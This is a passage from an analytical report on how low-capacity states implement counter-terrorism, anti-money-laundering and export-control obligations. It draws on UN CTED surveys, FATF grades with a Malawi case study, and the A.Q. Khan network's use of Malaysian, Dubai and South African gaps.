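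CTED agreed with the Pacific states about the threat, but argued that they should do more because terrorists might use a poorly controlled country as a haven. In 2009 it also suggested that terrorism could spread to the Pacific from South Asia, which had not happened by 2021. That doesn't disprove the haven argument, because a financier or fugitive could pass through without attacking anyone, but CTED had no sign of foreign fighters using the region.

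Pacific governments have built working institutions for crimes that trouble them more than terrorism does. A regional network against drug smuggling and other transnational crime had 28 locally staffed units across 20 Pacific island states and territories. CTED thought that governments could adapt such measures to terrorism if they needed to. This suggests that the gap in counter-terrorism measures is partly due to terrorism's low relevance to these states, and not only to a shortage of staff.

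### How far to trust the surveys

Both surveys rest on what CTED calls its experts' professional judgement. The experts count the states that have "adequately" or "partially" met a duty, but readers can't see which answers separate the two ratings. Without the states' names, outsiders can't check most of the findings against national records or test whether the poorest states did worst.

By 2009, the Committee had visited only six of the 23 states in West and Central Africa and none of the 12 in the Pacific. Central African governments had reported so little that CTED often couldn't tell whether police and border measures existed. Some of the later gains may therefore reflect better information about laws that already existed. The 1540 matrix has the same problem. The 2021 survey gives a worldwide total of visits but no longer gives the number of states CTED had visited in each of these subregions.

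Some passages barely changed in the 12 years between the surveys. Both say in almost the same words that Pacific governments regard the threat as low and put police resources into other crimes. This may still have been true in 2021, but the wording doesn't show that anyone had checked again.

The bluntest negative findings deserve the most trust, because CTED needs governments' cooperation and has little reason to exaggerate their failures. A state could also easily disprove a claim that nobody in its subregion had frozen assets or tried a terrorism case. Finer judgements, such as whether an intelligence unit is functional, are weaker evidence. All the findings are getting old, and soldiers have since seized power in Burkina Faso and Niger.

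### Do states act on the recommendations?

Bonnefont and colleagues consulted Committee members, other governments, UN officials and civil society groups in 2021. Many assumed that CTED's work had improved counter-terrorism, but Bonnefont and colleagues found no objective data to support this. They recommended that the Committee track what states did with its advice.

In Resolution 2617 that December, the Council asked for something similar, a review of CTED's work that would include the "effectiveness, timeliness and impact" of its visits and recommendations. Four years later, in November 2025, the review was still not available to the public or to most UN members, according to Fink in The Global Observatory. Fink, who once worked at CTED, added that it was unclear how far states acted on the reports, and that CTED finished some reports long after the visit and never finished others.

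However, Finland published its assessment report, and Hungary followed in July 2026 with one containing 72 recommendations. Fink lists Switzerland, Greece, the Philippines, South Africa, Qatar and the Maldives as states that voluntarily told the Committee what they had done, and finds CTED's impact easier to identify in such cases. Confidential reports can also be useful. Between 2018 and 2021, CTED gave other UN bodies a list of 705 high-priority needs for assistance in 42 states, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *New Report*.

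These examples are weak evidence about low-capacity states. Finland and Hungary are both EU members, and none of the countries on Fink's list is in West Africa, Central Africa or the Pacific. Governments that report back can also choose which recommendations to mention. Few governments had reported back by February 2022, when Indonesia became only the sixth state to brief the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee on its follow-up.

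The Sahel is a rare case where it is possible to trace what followed a recommendation. After visits to three states in 2018, the Committee recommended that their armies adopt procedures for securing crime scenes and make more use of standard forms for recording key information. By 2021, one Sahel state, which had pioneered such a form, was writing procedures for capturing suspects and preserving evidence, according to CTED. But the chief justices of six countries in the region had called for better arrest records in March 2018, and the United States and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime were helping to write the procedures. CTED may have contributed, but its effect cannot be separated from theirs.

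### The 2025 renewal and the budget cuts

On 29 December 2025, two days before CTED's mandate was due to expire, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2810. It extended the mandate until 5 January 2029 and left CTED's tasks unchanged, without requiring better evidence of impact. According to Security Council Report, the members had disagreed only about the length of the extension. The United States wanted the mandate to end in March 2028, while the other 14 members preferred the usual four years.

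Money is a more immediate constraint. The UN began a cost-cutting programme called UN80 in 2025. *Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) describes its effects on the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, a separate body that runs aid projects. The office's small human rights and gender section lost a human rights officer, one of its four gender specialists and two support staff.

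The cuts' effect on CTED's visits is harder to see. Judging by its running totals, CTED made about eight visits a year between late 2021 and September 2024, with pandemic travel restrictions in place for part of that time, and about nine a year from then until June 2026. The pace had not fallen by June 2026, but the cuts came late in the period, and the totals exclude visits that CTED planned and then cancelled.

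Some of CTED's other work now relies on donors. The Republic of Korea paid for a delegation to Sri Lanka in September 2026 to discuss the oversight of intelligence agencies, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *News Articles*. Most of the people Bonnefont and colleagues consulted in 2021 wanted CTED to keep relying on the UN's regular budget because it gave the assessors more independence.

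## Why do FATF evaluations find good laws and weak results in poorer states?

Unlike CTED, FATF and its regional bodies publish each jurisdiction's grades, with separate grades for laws and results. The grades show a similar gap between laws and their use across illicit finance as a whole, and are detailed enough to test some of the explanations for it.

### How the two sets of grades work

A mutual evaluation produces 51 grades. Forty of them, one for each Recommendation, measure technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws, powers and institutions exist. The other 11 measure effectiveness, or how far the country achieves a set of goals called Immediate Outcomes. These include prosecuting money launderers, confiscating criminal profits and preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. FATF (2022) defines four grades on each scale:

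| Technical compliance | Shortcomings | Effectiveness | Goal achieved | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | To a very large extent | Minor |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | To a large extent | Moderate |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | To some extent | Major |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Negligibly or not at all | Fundamental |

The top two grades on each scale count as a pass. On the wording alone, effectiveness looks like the easier test, because a result that needs moderate improvements passes while a law with moderate shortcomings fails.

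A good rating is harder to get for results than for laws, because a country must demonstrate its results to the assessors. That takes statistics, case files and officials with the time to explain them, so a government that keeps poor records may get a lower rating than its performance deserves.

### What FATF found in 2022

FATF's first public stocktake, in April 2022, drew on evaluations of 120 jurisdictions. FATF reported that satisfactory technical compliance had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%, but that effectiveness averaged 21%.

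Jurisdictions that belonged only to a regional body were much further behind FATF members on results than on laws. They averaged 73% for technical compliance, compared with 85% for FATF members, and 14% for effectiveness, compared with 43%.

About half of the jurisdictions (52%) had adequate laws on disclosing who really owns a company, but only 9% were substantially effective in this area. Over 80% of FATF members scored substantial or high on understanding and responding to their own risks, compared with 19% of other jurisdictions.

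The trade news site AML Intelligence called the claim of a jump from 36% to 76% creative, because FATF does not give countries an overall compliance grade. Only the Cayman Islands, Macau, Malta and Uruguay had passed all 40 Recommendations at the time. The 76% makes more sense as the average share of Recommendations that a jurisdiction had passed.

The starting figure also predates the current evaluations, which began in 2013, so it presumably measures compliance with an older version of the rules. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index*, a ranking of money-laundering risk, shows a gain in technical compliance of 12 percentage points since 2013. The Institute attributes much of this gain to weaker countries catching up. Laws have clearly improved, but probably by less than FATF's headline figure suggests.

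### Ratings by income

FATF's division between members and non-members is only a rough guide to wealth, since Brazil and India are members and Bermuda is not. FATF (2025), which lists every country's grades as of January 2025, allows a more direct comparison. The first 30 jurisdictions in alphabetical order, from Albania to Cape Verde, had passed 78% of their Recommendations and 20% of their outcomes, almost the same as the averages in the 2022 stocktake. The table below sorts them by the World Bank's income groups for the year to June 2025 and shows the average number of passes in each group.

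| Income group | Jurisdictions | Recommendations, first evaluation (of 40) | Recommendations, latest review (of 40) | Outcomes (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 3.2 |
| Upper-middle | 8 | 24.8 | 29.9 | 2.5 |
| Lower-middle and low | 9 | 22.4 | 27.0 | 0.6 |

On average, the nine poorer countries had passed about three-quarters as many Recommendations as the high-income group, but only about a sixth as many outcomes. Six of the nine (Angola, Benin, Bhutan, Burkina Faso, Cameroon and Cape Verde) had passed no outcomes. Burkina Faso is the only low-income country in the sample, so these averages are weak evidence about the poorest states.

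Income does not fully explain the results. Bangladesh passed three outcomes, including the one on investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing. Four high-income jurisdictions passed none: Bulgaria and three small island jurisdictions, Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados and the British Virgin Islands.

Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money*, found a similar pattern in data covering almost every country. Wealth and population were the main predictors of both kinds of grade. On a four-point scale, a doubling of income per head was associated with a rise of 0.16 to 0.27 points, and a doubling of population with a rise of 0.05 to 0.15. Fracassi and colleagues suggest that compliance has large fixed costs. A country of 100,000 people needs a financial intelligence unit and a company registry just as a country of 50 million does, but it has far fewer taxpayers to fund them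 and graduates to staff them.

Richer states also do badly on some goals. In FATF's 2022 stocktake, 97% of the assessed countries scored low or moderate on how well banks, lawyers, estate agents and other private businesses guard against money laundering. Only 10% supervised those businesses effectively. In the January 2025 table, Australia, Austria, Belgium and Canada were all graded moderate on private-sector prevention. Canada was graded low on company ownership, as was Benin. Austria had the lowest grade for using financial intelligence and for prosecuting money laundering. Austria and Canada can afford investigators, so something other than a lack of money must explain their low grades, such as weak political will or resistance from the businesses concerned.

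### New grades for laws, old grades for results

The gap between the two scores comes partly from how evaluators update them. After an evaluation, a country reports what it has fixed, and its regional body can raise the technical grades but normally leaves the effectiveness grades unchanged. ESAAMLG, the regional body for Eastern and Southern Africa, reviewed Madagascar's laws in its *1st Enhanced Follow-Up & Re-Rating Report* (2020) and left the country's results to a later assessment. It expects countries to correct most or all of their technical shortcomings by the end of the second year of follow-up.

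Botswana is an extreme case. It passed two of the 39 Recommendations that applied to it in 2017, and 32 by January 2023. Its effectiveness grades still dated from 2017, and none was a pass. The newspaper Dawn reported in 2022 that Pakistan had passed 38 of the 40 Recommendations but had a low grade on ten of the 11 outcomes. Nobody had regraded either country's effectiveness since the laws changed, so these figures don't show that the new laws failed. Richer countries have old grades too. Australia's effectiveness grades in the January 2025 table date from April 2015.

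A fairer comparison uses both sets of grades from the original evaluation. The nine poorer countries passed 56% of the Recommendations and 5% of the outcomes, a gap of 51 percentage points. With the latest technical grades, the gap is 62 points. Updating only the technical grades therefore explains a little under a fifth of the 62-point gap, and the rest already existed when the assessors visited. The original grades also suggest that these countries' laws were mediocre rather than good at first. The laws improved during follow-up.

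Family Wealth Report, summarising the Basel Institute's 2024 index, put average effectiveness worldwide at 28%, down from 30% in 2021. Most countries' effectiveness grades don't change between evaluations, so the drop is weak evidence that any country got worse. It probably reflects low scores in newly evaluated countries.

Better data are coming, but poorer countries will wait longer for them. FATF began a fifth round of evaluations under a revised method in 2024, but its regional bodies will switch to that method only after they finish the previous round. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* now lists the two rounds in separate tables, and FATF was still updating the older one in November 2026.

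### Malawi's laws and results

Malawi is one of the world's least developed countries, and it was not among the 24 jurisdictions on the grey list in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025). Assessors from the regional body for Eastern and Southern Africa spent 12 days there in November 2018. Their evaluation, ESAAMLG's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2019), called Malawi's legal and institutional framework "generally solid". Its account of what officials did with that framework is more mixed:

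| Goal | Laws and institutions | Practice by November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Using financial intelligence | An independent intelligence authority with access to many databases | Good reports for the police, but based mostly on information from banks |
| Prosecuting money laundering | A "solid" framework for investigations | Some successful cases, but few compared with the amount of crime, and none against a company |
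| Confiscating criminal profits | A "solid" framework and a new forfeiture unit | Low totals from 2013 to 2017; the unit was short of resources |
| Prosecuting terrorist financing | An offence, with gaps in the definitions | No cases, and no dedicated police capacity |
| Freezing assets under UN sanctions | A legal framework and a national panel to enforce it | Only large commercial banks applied the sanctions systematically and without delay |
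| Identifying company owners | No duty to record the real owner when registering a company | An under-resourced registrar who could not monitor companies |

Malawi did best on a crime that mattered at home, the Cashgate scandal, in which officials in several government departments stole large sums of public money. The intelligence authority, police and prosecutors shared information and formed joint teams to pursue the money. Some of the Cashgate cases succeeded, as did some wildlife cases. Investigators rarely looked into the finances behind other crimes, such as tax fraud, smuggling and drug trafficking.

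ESAAMLG's assessors repeatedly noted that the police, the forfeiture unit and the company registrar were short of resources, as was the intelligence authority for its supervision of estate agents. Officials sometimes improvised. For example, the panel responsible for UN sanctions had not yet issued any procedures, so the intelligence authority downloaded the sanctions list from the UN website and forwarded it to supervisors and businesses, though not systematically.

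Poor records also counted against Malawi. It exchanged information with other countries but had no proper system for tracking requests for legal help. The assessors couldn't tell how many requests officials had handled or how long they took, and Malawi may have been better at this work than its records showed.

Company ownership is an exception to the pattern of good laws and weak results, because no law required companies to report who owned them. Even a well-staffed registry could not have given the police that information.

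### Too few people or too little time?

A shortage of staff and money explains much of what the assessors saw in Malawi. Passing laws costs less than enforcing them, so if capacity is the main constraint, poor and very small countries should lag furthest on effectiveness, and the international data show that they do. The explanation works less well for individual countries. Bulgaria is richer than Bangladesh but passed fewer effectiveness outcomes, so differences in governments' choices or in the obstacles they face must also matter.

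A more hopeful explanation is that the laws were new. FATF attributes many low grades for understanding risk to governments not yet having had time to act. More than half of the countries it examined had recently completed their first national risk assessment, and most of those belonged only to regional bodies. In Malawi, the forfeiture unit was nine months old when the assessors arrived. The intelligence authority gained its enforcement powers in 2017 and began receiving customs reports on cash crossing the border only in July 2018. Nobody could have expected these changes to produce many convictions by November.

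Delay is a less convincing explanation for the older parts of Malawi's system. The country began working against money laundering in 2006 and completed its first national risk assessment in 2013. Five years later, the assessors still found that agencies lacked the resources to deal with the risks identified in that assessment. New units in a poor country can stay under-resourced for years.

The fifth-round grades will allow a better test. If delay was the main problem, effectiveness grades should rise sharply in countries that changed their laws shortly before their last evaluation. If the main problem was a lack of capacity, they should rise mainly where budgets and staff have grown.

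### Laws for show

Some governments may pass laws mainly to satisfy the assessors. Development economists call this isomorphic mimicry, in which a state wins approval by copying the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, whether or not the copies work. This can happen without bad faith, because an official who sincerely wants to stop money laundering may still spend the year on the tasks that the next review will grade.

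FATF's follow-up process encourages governments to put legal reform ahead of enforcement. A government can raise its technical grades within a year or two by amending statutes and issuing regulations. If it spends the same money on training detectives, its effectiveness grades will probably not change for years. An overstretched ministry that wants to avoid the grey list therefore gains more from hiring a legal drafter.

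The timing of reforms is consistent with this. Fracassi and colleagues found that over 85% of the improvement in technical compliance happens in the three years between an evaluation and its follow-up report, and less than 15% in the seven or so years before the next evaluation. Governments also prepare for the assessors' visit. In a sample of 59 countries in the 2022 stocktake, nearly two-thirds had finished a risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and don't focus on results.

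Governments that intend to enforce their laws may also rush to pass them before a deadline, so the timing alone can't show that the laws are empty. Fracassi and colleagues also have evidence that some of the change is real. They compared each country under evaluation with five similar countries that were not, using a schedule that FATF sets years ahead. Countries under evaluation detected 31% more money-laundering cases, which would not have happened if governments had changed only their laws.

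However, 31% is an average across rich and poor countries, and poor countries may have contributed little to it. The same study found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud in the four years after an evaluation. Fracassi and colleagues warn that crime data are poor and that four years may be too short. Better detection can also raise the number of recorded crimes while the real number falls.

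### The "rhino horn"

Researchers compared FATF's activity in each country with broader measures of governance and crime control. They plotted each country's scores on a spider diagram, which has a spoke for each indicator. In smaller economies, technical compliance stuck out far beyond the other indicators, a pattern they called the "rhino horn" effect. They also found little correlation between the amount of FATF activity, a country's effectiveness grades, and good outcomes in governance and crime prevention. FATF's pressure had mostly raised technical compliance.

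Laws are cheap compared with courts and police forces, so technical compliance would stand out from the other indicators whether the cause was poverty, delay or imitation. The weak correlations are more useful, because they count against the idea that better laws will eventually produce better results without further help. If that were true, years of FATF attention should have left some trace in the other indicators.

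FATF devoted much of its attention to lower-middle-income countries and the least to rich ones. If it concentrates on countries with serious problems, those countries could look worse than the ones it left alone even if its help is working, just as hospital patients are less healthy than people at home. Fracassi and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the evaluation schedule does not depend on a country's wealth or trade, and they did find an effect on money-laundering cases. The two findings are compatible because an evaluation can lead to more investigations without noticeably improving a country's courts or reducing its crime.

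### Standards written for other economies

The standards may also fit poor economies badly. FATF's members are mostly high-income countries, and many of the Recommendations concern banks, professional advisers and formal companies. *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, published by the London security institute RUSI, notes that more than half the population of sub-Saharan Africa has no bank account. Even a perfect system for checking bank customers would miss much of such an economy.

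FATF also keeps adding requirements. In 2018 and 2019 it extended Recommendation 15, which covers new technologies, to virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies. Five of the nine poorer countries in the January 2025 sample (Bangladesh, Benin, Bhutan, Burkina Faso and Cambodia) had originally received the top grade for this recommendation. All five later dropped to a failing grade, three of them to the lowest. The standard had become more demanding, and the countries had probably not weakened their laws. A few officials had to learn about a new industry while still working on the old requirements.

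Three of the 11 outcomes graded for effectiveness deal with the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Malawi had never had a terrorist attack or a known case of terrorist financing, but the scale has no "not applicable" grade. A low-risk country can still pass if it persuades the assessors that it would notice a case. Malawi could hardly make that argument, because its police had nobody dedicated to detecting terrorist financing. It is a separate question whether a government with so few investigators should have assigned one to this work.

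FATF replies that the rules are flexible. According to U4, countries are supposed to carry out the Recommendations through measures adapted to their own circumstances. That is reasonable, but a ministry needs skilled people to work out which measures it can safely simplify and to defend the choice to assessors. Copying the full set of rules is easier, which may be one reason states with the fewest experts adopt laws they can't use.

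Poor fit does not fully explain what went wrong in Malawi. Corruption was the country's largest source of dirty money, and FATF's system is meant to trace stolen public funds. Part of the difficulty was that the money left the country. ESAAMLG's assessors found that people laundered Malawian proceeds abroad more often than they laundered foreign proceeds in Malawi. Even an excellent Malawian police force would have needed foreign banks and company registries to identify the money's owners, and many richer states also have poor grades for transparency of company ownership.

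## How did the A.Q. Khan network use countries with weak controls?

A.Q. Khan's smuggling network used gaps in several countries' controls at once to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. An empty box in a 1540 matrix or a low FATF grade can point to such a gap, but it doesn't show that a smuggler ever used it. The network's history is therefore a test of whether weak controls matter in third countries, meaning those that neither developed the technology nor want to use it.

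In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that helped develop gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) reports that he returned to Pakistan in 1975, probably with centrifuge designs and a list of about 100 suppliers. He used his European contacts to buy parts for Pakistan's own weapons programme, and by the late 1980s he was also selling. Libya placed the largest order in 1997, for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges and help running it. The US government valued the deal at $100 million.

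### From a Malaysian factory to an Italian port

The Libyan plant needed about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (RUSI, 2023), by the proliferation researcher Daniel Salisbury. The network had some of them made by Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company with a factory near Kuala Lumpur and about 30 permanent staff. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged this. He also organised much of the network's shipping and finance.

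Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published the first detailed account of what followed, based largely on interviews with Tahir. In 2001 Tahir offered SCOPE a contract for what he described as oil and gas parts. A Swiss consultant he recommended supervised the work. SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003 for a total of about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million). The contract covered about 15% of the components the network meant to supply to Libya, according to *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005).

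In Dubai, the network repackaged the last consignment and loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. American intelligence was following the cargo. On 4 October 2003 the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, where American and Italian officials removed five containers. The containers held about 25,000 centrifuge parts, according to the Taipei Times (2008). Officers from the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, told the Malaysian police about the factory only on 10 November, about three months after the last consignment had left Malaysia. Libya publicly gave up its weapons programmes in December.

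Breivik and Toft report that the searchers apparently overlooked one crate of parts during the seizure. It reached Libya, and the Libyans then declared it. Tahir also told the police that a Turkish supplier's goods had travelled on the same ship without trouble, and that he had sent another consignment to Libya through Dubai two weeks later.

The police report is not a neutral source, because the police answered to the prime minister's government and his son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company. The police cleared SCOPE of knowingly helping the network. Dawn's *Malaysian police report implicates Dr A.Q. Khan* (2004) noted that the report instead asked international inspectors to investigate "several individuals from Europe". The Malaysian opposition leader Lim Kit Siang called for an all-party inquiry so that people could believe the exoneration, and American officials reportedly doubted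 it. The report's main sequence of events agrees with other accounts, but the claim that SCOPE's managers knew nothing is harder to check because it rests on the word of Tahir, the company's staff and the police.

### What each country supplied

The network divided its work between countries, and the legal weakness was different in each:

| Place | What the network obtained there | Controls at the time |
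|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs and used centrifuges | No explicit international commitment to control exports; Khan's laboratory reportedly avoided customs inspection |
| Malaysia | Manufacture of aluminium parts | The nuclear licensing law did not cover the parts |
| Dubai | Trans-shipment, brokering and payments | Little clear duty to examine goods passing through |
| South Africa | Manufacture of piping and gas-handling equipment; re-export of a machine tool | Suitable laws, but poor enforcement |
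| Western Europe and Turkey | Engineers, machinery, components and middlemen | Licensing of complete centrifuges and their major parts, but not of many basic components; slow or light punishment |

Malaysia had the most obvious gap in its law. The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law, and Blackford agrees. The police also concluded that Malaysia had broken no treaty. The country had not signed the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about a country's nuclear activities, and the police argued that the protocol would not have covered these parts anyway. Blackford corrects this last claim, noting that Malaysia would have had to report the parts' export if it had been following the protocol.

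A better law might not have been enough. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to specialists at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and nuclear research institute, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts came from a centrifuge. The police wanted to excuse the company, so they had a reason to stress this. But if nuclear specialists were unsure even after a tip from two intelligence agencies, a customs officer in 2002 would probably have let the boxes through. An export licensing law could still have helped by requiring SCOPE itself to compare its products with a control list and ask who would use them, which would have made the firm harder to fool.

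Dubai mattered more to the network than any single factory. The network used Tahir's computer company there as a front for shipments and money transfers. Besides the SCOPE parts, it sent a South African machine tool and Turkish electrical equipment through Dubai. Tahir told the police that he had arranged a shipment of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran by the same route in 1994 or 1995, and that the Iranian side had paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. A customs service that examined suspicious cargo in Dubai would have had several chances to find part of the network, while a stricter law in Malaysia would have affected only one supplier.

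### Suppliers in countries with export controls

South Africa had most of what Malaysia lacked. It had a non-proliferation law, had brought the Additional Protocol into force, and belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary group of exporting states that agree on which nuclear goods to control. Yet its authorities had allowed a local company, Tradefin Engineering, to export a computer-controlled lathe to Dubai. The lathe was on the group's control list and later turned up in Libya.

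In September 2004, almost a year after the seizure at Taranto, South African police raided a factory outside Johannesburg. They found a two-storey steel system packed in 11 freight containers for shipment to Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. It could have served 1,000 centrifuges. The authorities had apparently known nothing about the work until foreign investigators told them. Blackford thinks the shipment could well have left the country unnoticed if the network had not already been exposed.

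South Africa's membership of the suppliers' group could even help a smuggler. In a separate case in 2003, a broker in South Africa obtained American electrical devices that can be used in nuclear weapons and sent them on to Pakistan. American exporters needed a licence to sell the devices to Pakistan but not to South Africa, which counted as a trusted destination. South African officials let the shipment through, but American investigators, acting on a tip, had already disabled the devices.

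European authorities already knew many of the suppliers there. Breivik and Toft found that governments had investigated or convicted most of the network's middlemen in the 1980s for supplying Pakistan, and that these middlemen were active again in the 1990s. The Dutch businessman Henk Slebos, who had met Khan at university, already had a conviction for re-exporting an American instrument. In the 1990s his firms sent about one shipment a week to Pakistan, although Dutch export control officials warned him several times. In 2005 a court sentenced him to four months in prison and imposed a large fine, and he appealed.

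Four executives of a Japanese manufacturer of measuring machines pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Malaysia. By early 2007, prosecutors in eight countries had charged about 15 people connected with the network. The longest sentence was a little over seven years. Governments gave each other little help. Germany asked Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Malaysia and South Africa for legal assistance in one case and received no answer.

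None of the countries that Breivik and Toft name as bases for the main participants was a least developed country. Khan travelled widely in Africa and reportedly owned a hotel in Mali, one of the eight states that have never reported to the 1540 Committee. But he placed his large manufacturing orders in countries with precision machine shops, reliable ports and international banks. The network needed a million accurately made parts, so very poor states had little to offer it, even though their controls may have been weaker than Malaysia's.

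### What makes a third country attractive

*Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks* (Salisbury, 2018) compares three networks that operated in Malaysia: Khan's, a set of Iranian buyers, and North Korean arms sellers. Procurement agents usually use a third country to hide the real buyer or seller from manufacturers, licensing officials and intelligence services. Khan used Malaysia to make the goods, which was less common.

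Salisbury concludes that a country's level of development and the agents' personal connections often matter as much as lax regulation. Malaysia had free trade zones, an electronics industry and a government that wanted to build a regional shipping hub. In 2017 the World Bank ranked it 24th of 190 economies for ease of doing business. These conditions attract smugglers for the same reasons they attract other traders.

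Tahir married a Malaysian woman in 1998 and gained permanent residency. According to the police, he first planned to make the components in Turkey with an associate, but changed his mind in 2001. Turkey already had experienced suppliers, so his personal ties plausibly help explain why he chose Malaysia, although weak controls may have made the choice easier.

The agents said little about regulation in the records that Salisbury examined, so the evidence can't show how much it mattered to them. He points out that this could mean they didn't care, or that the advantage was too obvious to mention. It could also mean that only careless agents get caught. All three cases also come from the same country, so they can't show why other smugglers avoided places with equally weak laws.

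A wider count does support the idea that procurement agents go where the trade is. Salisbury cites a review of 122 cases of Iranian procurement by Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London. China featured in 38 cases and the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, in 13. The United States had six, Austria five and Spain four. Malaysia had three, plus two shared with Singapore. The count includes only cases that became public, so it probably overstates the share of cases in countries that investigate thoroughly. Even so, missing laws can't easily explain the cases in the United States, Austria and Spain.

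Weak controls influenced where agents moved. In *Malaysia's Export Control Law* (2010), Stephanie Lieggi and Richard Sabatini describe how Malaysian ports became noticeably more popular with traffickers after Dubai tightened its trans-shipment controls under pressure from the United States and others. Iranian buyers in particular sent goods through Malaysia to avoid alarming the original suppliers. This is better evidence that gaps matter than the Khan case alone, because some of the traffic shifted when one port's rules changed. It also shows the limits of closing gaps one at a time, since Malaysia was a convenient replacement, with good shipping links and few controls on trans-shipment.

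### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia took more than six years after the seizure to pass a comprehensive law. Its government had long seen export controls as a threat to trade, as a foreign delegation reported after a visit in 2000. In 2004, Malaysia spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, in the Security Council debate before resolution 1540. Later that year, in its first report to the 1540 Committee, Malaysia admitted that it had no comprehensive system for controlling weapons-related exports. It also said that it did not need assistance and offered to consider helping other states.

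Lack of capacity is therefore a weak explanation for the delay. Lieggi and Sabatini blame insufficient money and technical resources for slow progress across Southeast Asia, and Malaysia later accepted help from the United States, Germany and Japan. But a state with major ports and a large electronics industry can hire lawyers and licensing officers. Malaysia gave export controls low priority, and they could have seriously harmed its trade.

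Malaysia reconsidered its position as more cases appeared. Between August 2008 and the spring of 2010, American authorities charged, convicted or sentenced people in at least six cases in which military technology had passed through the country. In February 2009 the American ambassador said publicly that Malaysia needed "the political will" to act. Najib Razak, who became prime minister that year, wanted warmer relations with Washington and recognised that weak controls stood in the way. Parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, just before President Barack Obama hosted a summit on nuclear security. Lieggi and Sabatini describe the act as one of many gifts that governments brought to the summit.

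The timing suggests diplomacy mattered more than fear of nuclear smuggling. American experts and officials had helped draft the law, but their advice was available before Najib took office. The new element was a leader who expected to gain from passing it.

The Act closed most of the gaps the network had used. It covered strategic goods passing through Malaysian ports and created a basis for controlling brokers. It also provided for a Strategic Trade Controller to run a single licensing system, and set prison sentences of at least five years. But diplomats in Malaysia told Lieggi and Sabatini that enforcement would be difficult, because many officials would hesitate to stop a valuable shipment without clear proof that the goods were for a weapon, and such proof is rarely available.

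Later cases partly support these doubts. Malaysia says it intercepted a North Korean arms shipment bound for Thailand in 2011. But in 2017, UN investigators reported that North Korea's intelligence service had been running an arms company from Malaysia. The authorities did not announce that they were closing the firms involved until after the news broke. By then, the Act had been in place for nearly seven years. Salisbury sees signs in all three of his Malaysian cases that the government was reluctant or unable to act, although he warns that the evidence is incomplete.

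American pressure has continued to shape Malaysia's export controls. A trade agreement with the United States commits Malaysia to mirror American controls, according to Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector*, and in 2025 the government began to require permits for exports of American AI chips. Malaysia made the commitment in the hope of protecting its semiconductor industry, which depends on American components. As in 2010, the prospect of a concrete benefit influenced Malaysia more than its general duty under resolution 1540 had.

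### Controls or intelligence?

The network could exploit any country outside the control system, which is the case for making controls universal. Blackford argues that loose controls anywhere can undermine the whole system, and credits resolution 1540 with making every state responsible for what leaves its borders. Export controls had some effect even before 2003. If they had failed completely, Iran and Libya could have bought their equipment from established suppliers and would have had less need for Khan.

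However, intelligence agencies made or prompted every major discovery in the Libyan case. They had sources inside the network, according to RUSI. They identified the containers on the BBC China and told Malaysia about SCOPE, and information from the wider investigation led South Africa to the 11 containers. No country the goods passed through seems to have found a shipment by routine inspection. The South African case especially weakens the argument that better laws would have stopped the network, because South Africa already had those laws.

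Intelligence agencies were also very slow to respond. Dutch officers began watching Khan in the early 1970s, but American intelligence officials persuaded them not to arrest him, in order to learn more about his activities. In the mid-1980s Western agencies noticed that he was ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and reportedly could not understand why. Iran first bought from the network in 1987. By the time of the seizure at Taranto, the network had been exporting for about 16 years, and three earlier consignments had left SCOPE.

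Researchers still disagree about how much harm those years did. Iran has since developed at least ten centrifuge models, but some researchers think a determined government could have succeeded without Khan. Libya unpacked little of what it bought, partly because it lacked the skilled people to use it. Some of the used equipment was so poor that Khan had to replace it. The gaps in Malaysia's and Dubai's controls clearly helped Libya obtain parts, but nobody can say how close those parts brought it to a bomb.

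A government needs legal powers to act on a tip, so laws and intelligence are also less separate than the debate suggests. In the 1970s, the Dutch authorities learned that two companies were about to send Pakistan 6,200 unfinished centrifuge tubes. No export ban covered the tubes, so the authorities could only ask the companies not to send them, and the companies delivered them anyway. Malaysia had no non-proliferation law under which to charge Tahir, so it detained him without charge as a threat to national security. South Africa missed the factory on its own territory, but once it had the information, it could seize the containers and charge two men under existing laws.

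## How does North Korea evade sanctions through states that enforce them weakly?

Very poor states were of little use to the Khan network, which needed precision factories, but they are more useful to North Korea. It sells weapons, repairs, building work and labour abroad, so it needs customers, bank accounts and flags for its ships, all of which a poor country can provide.

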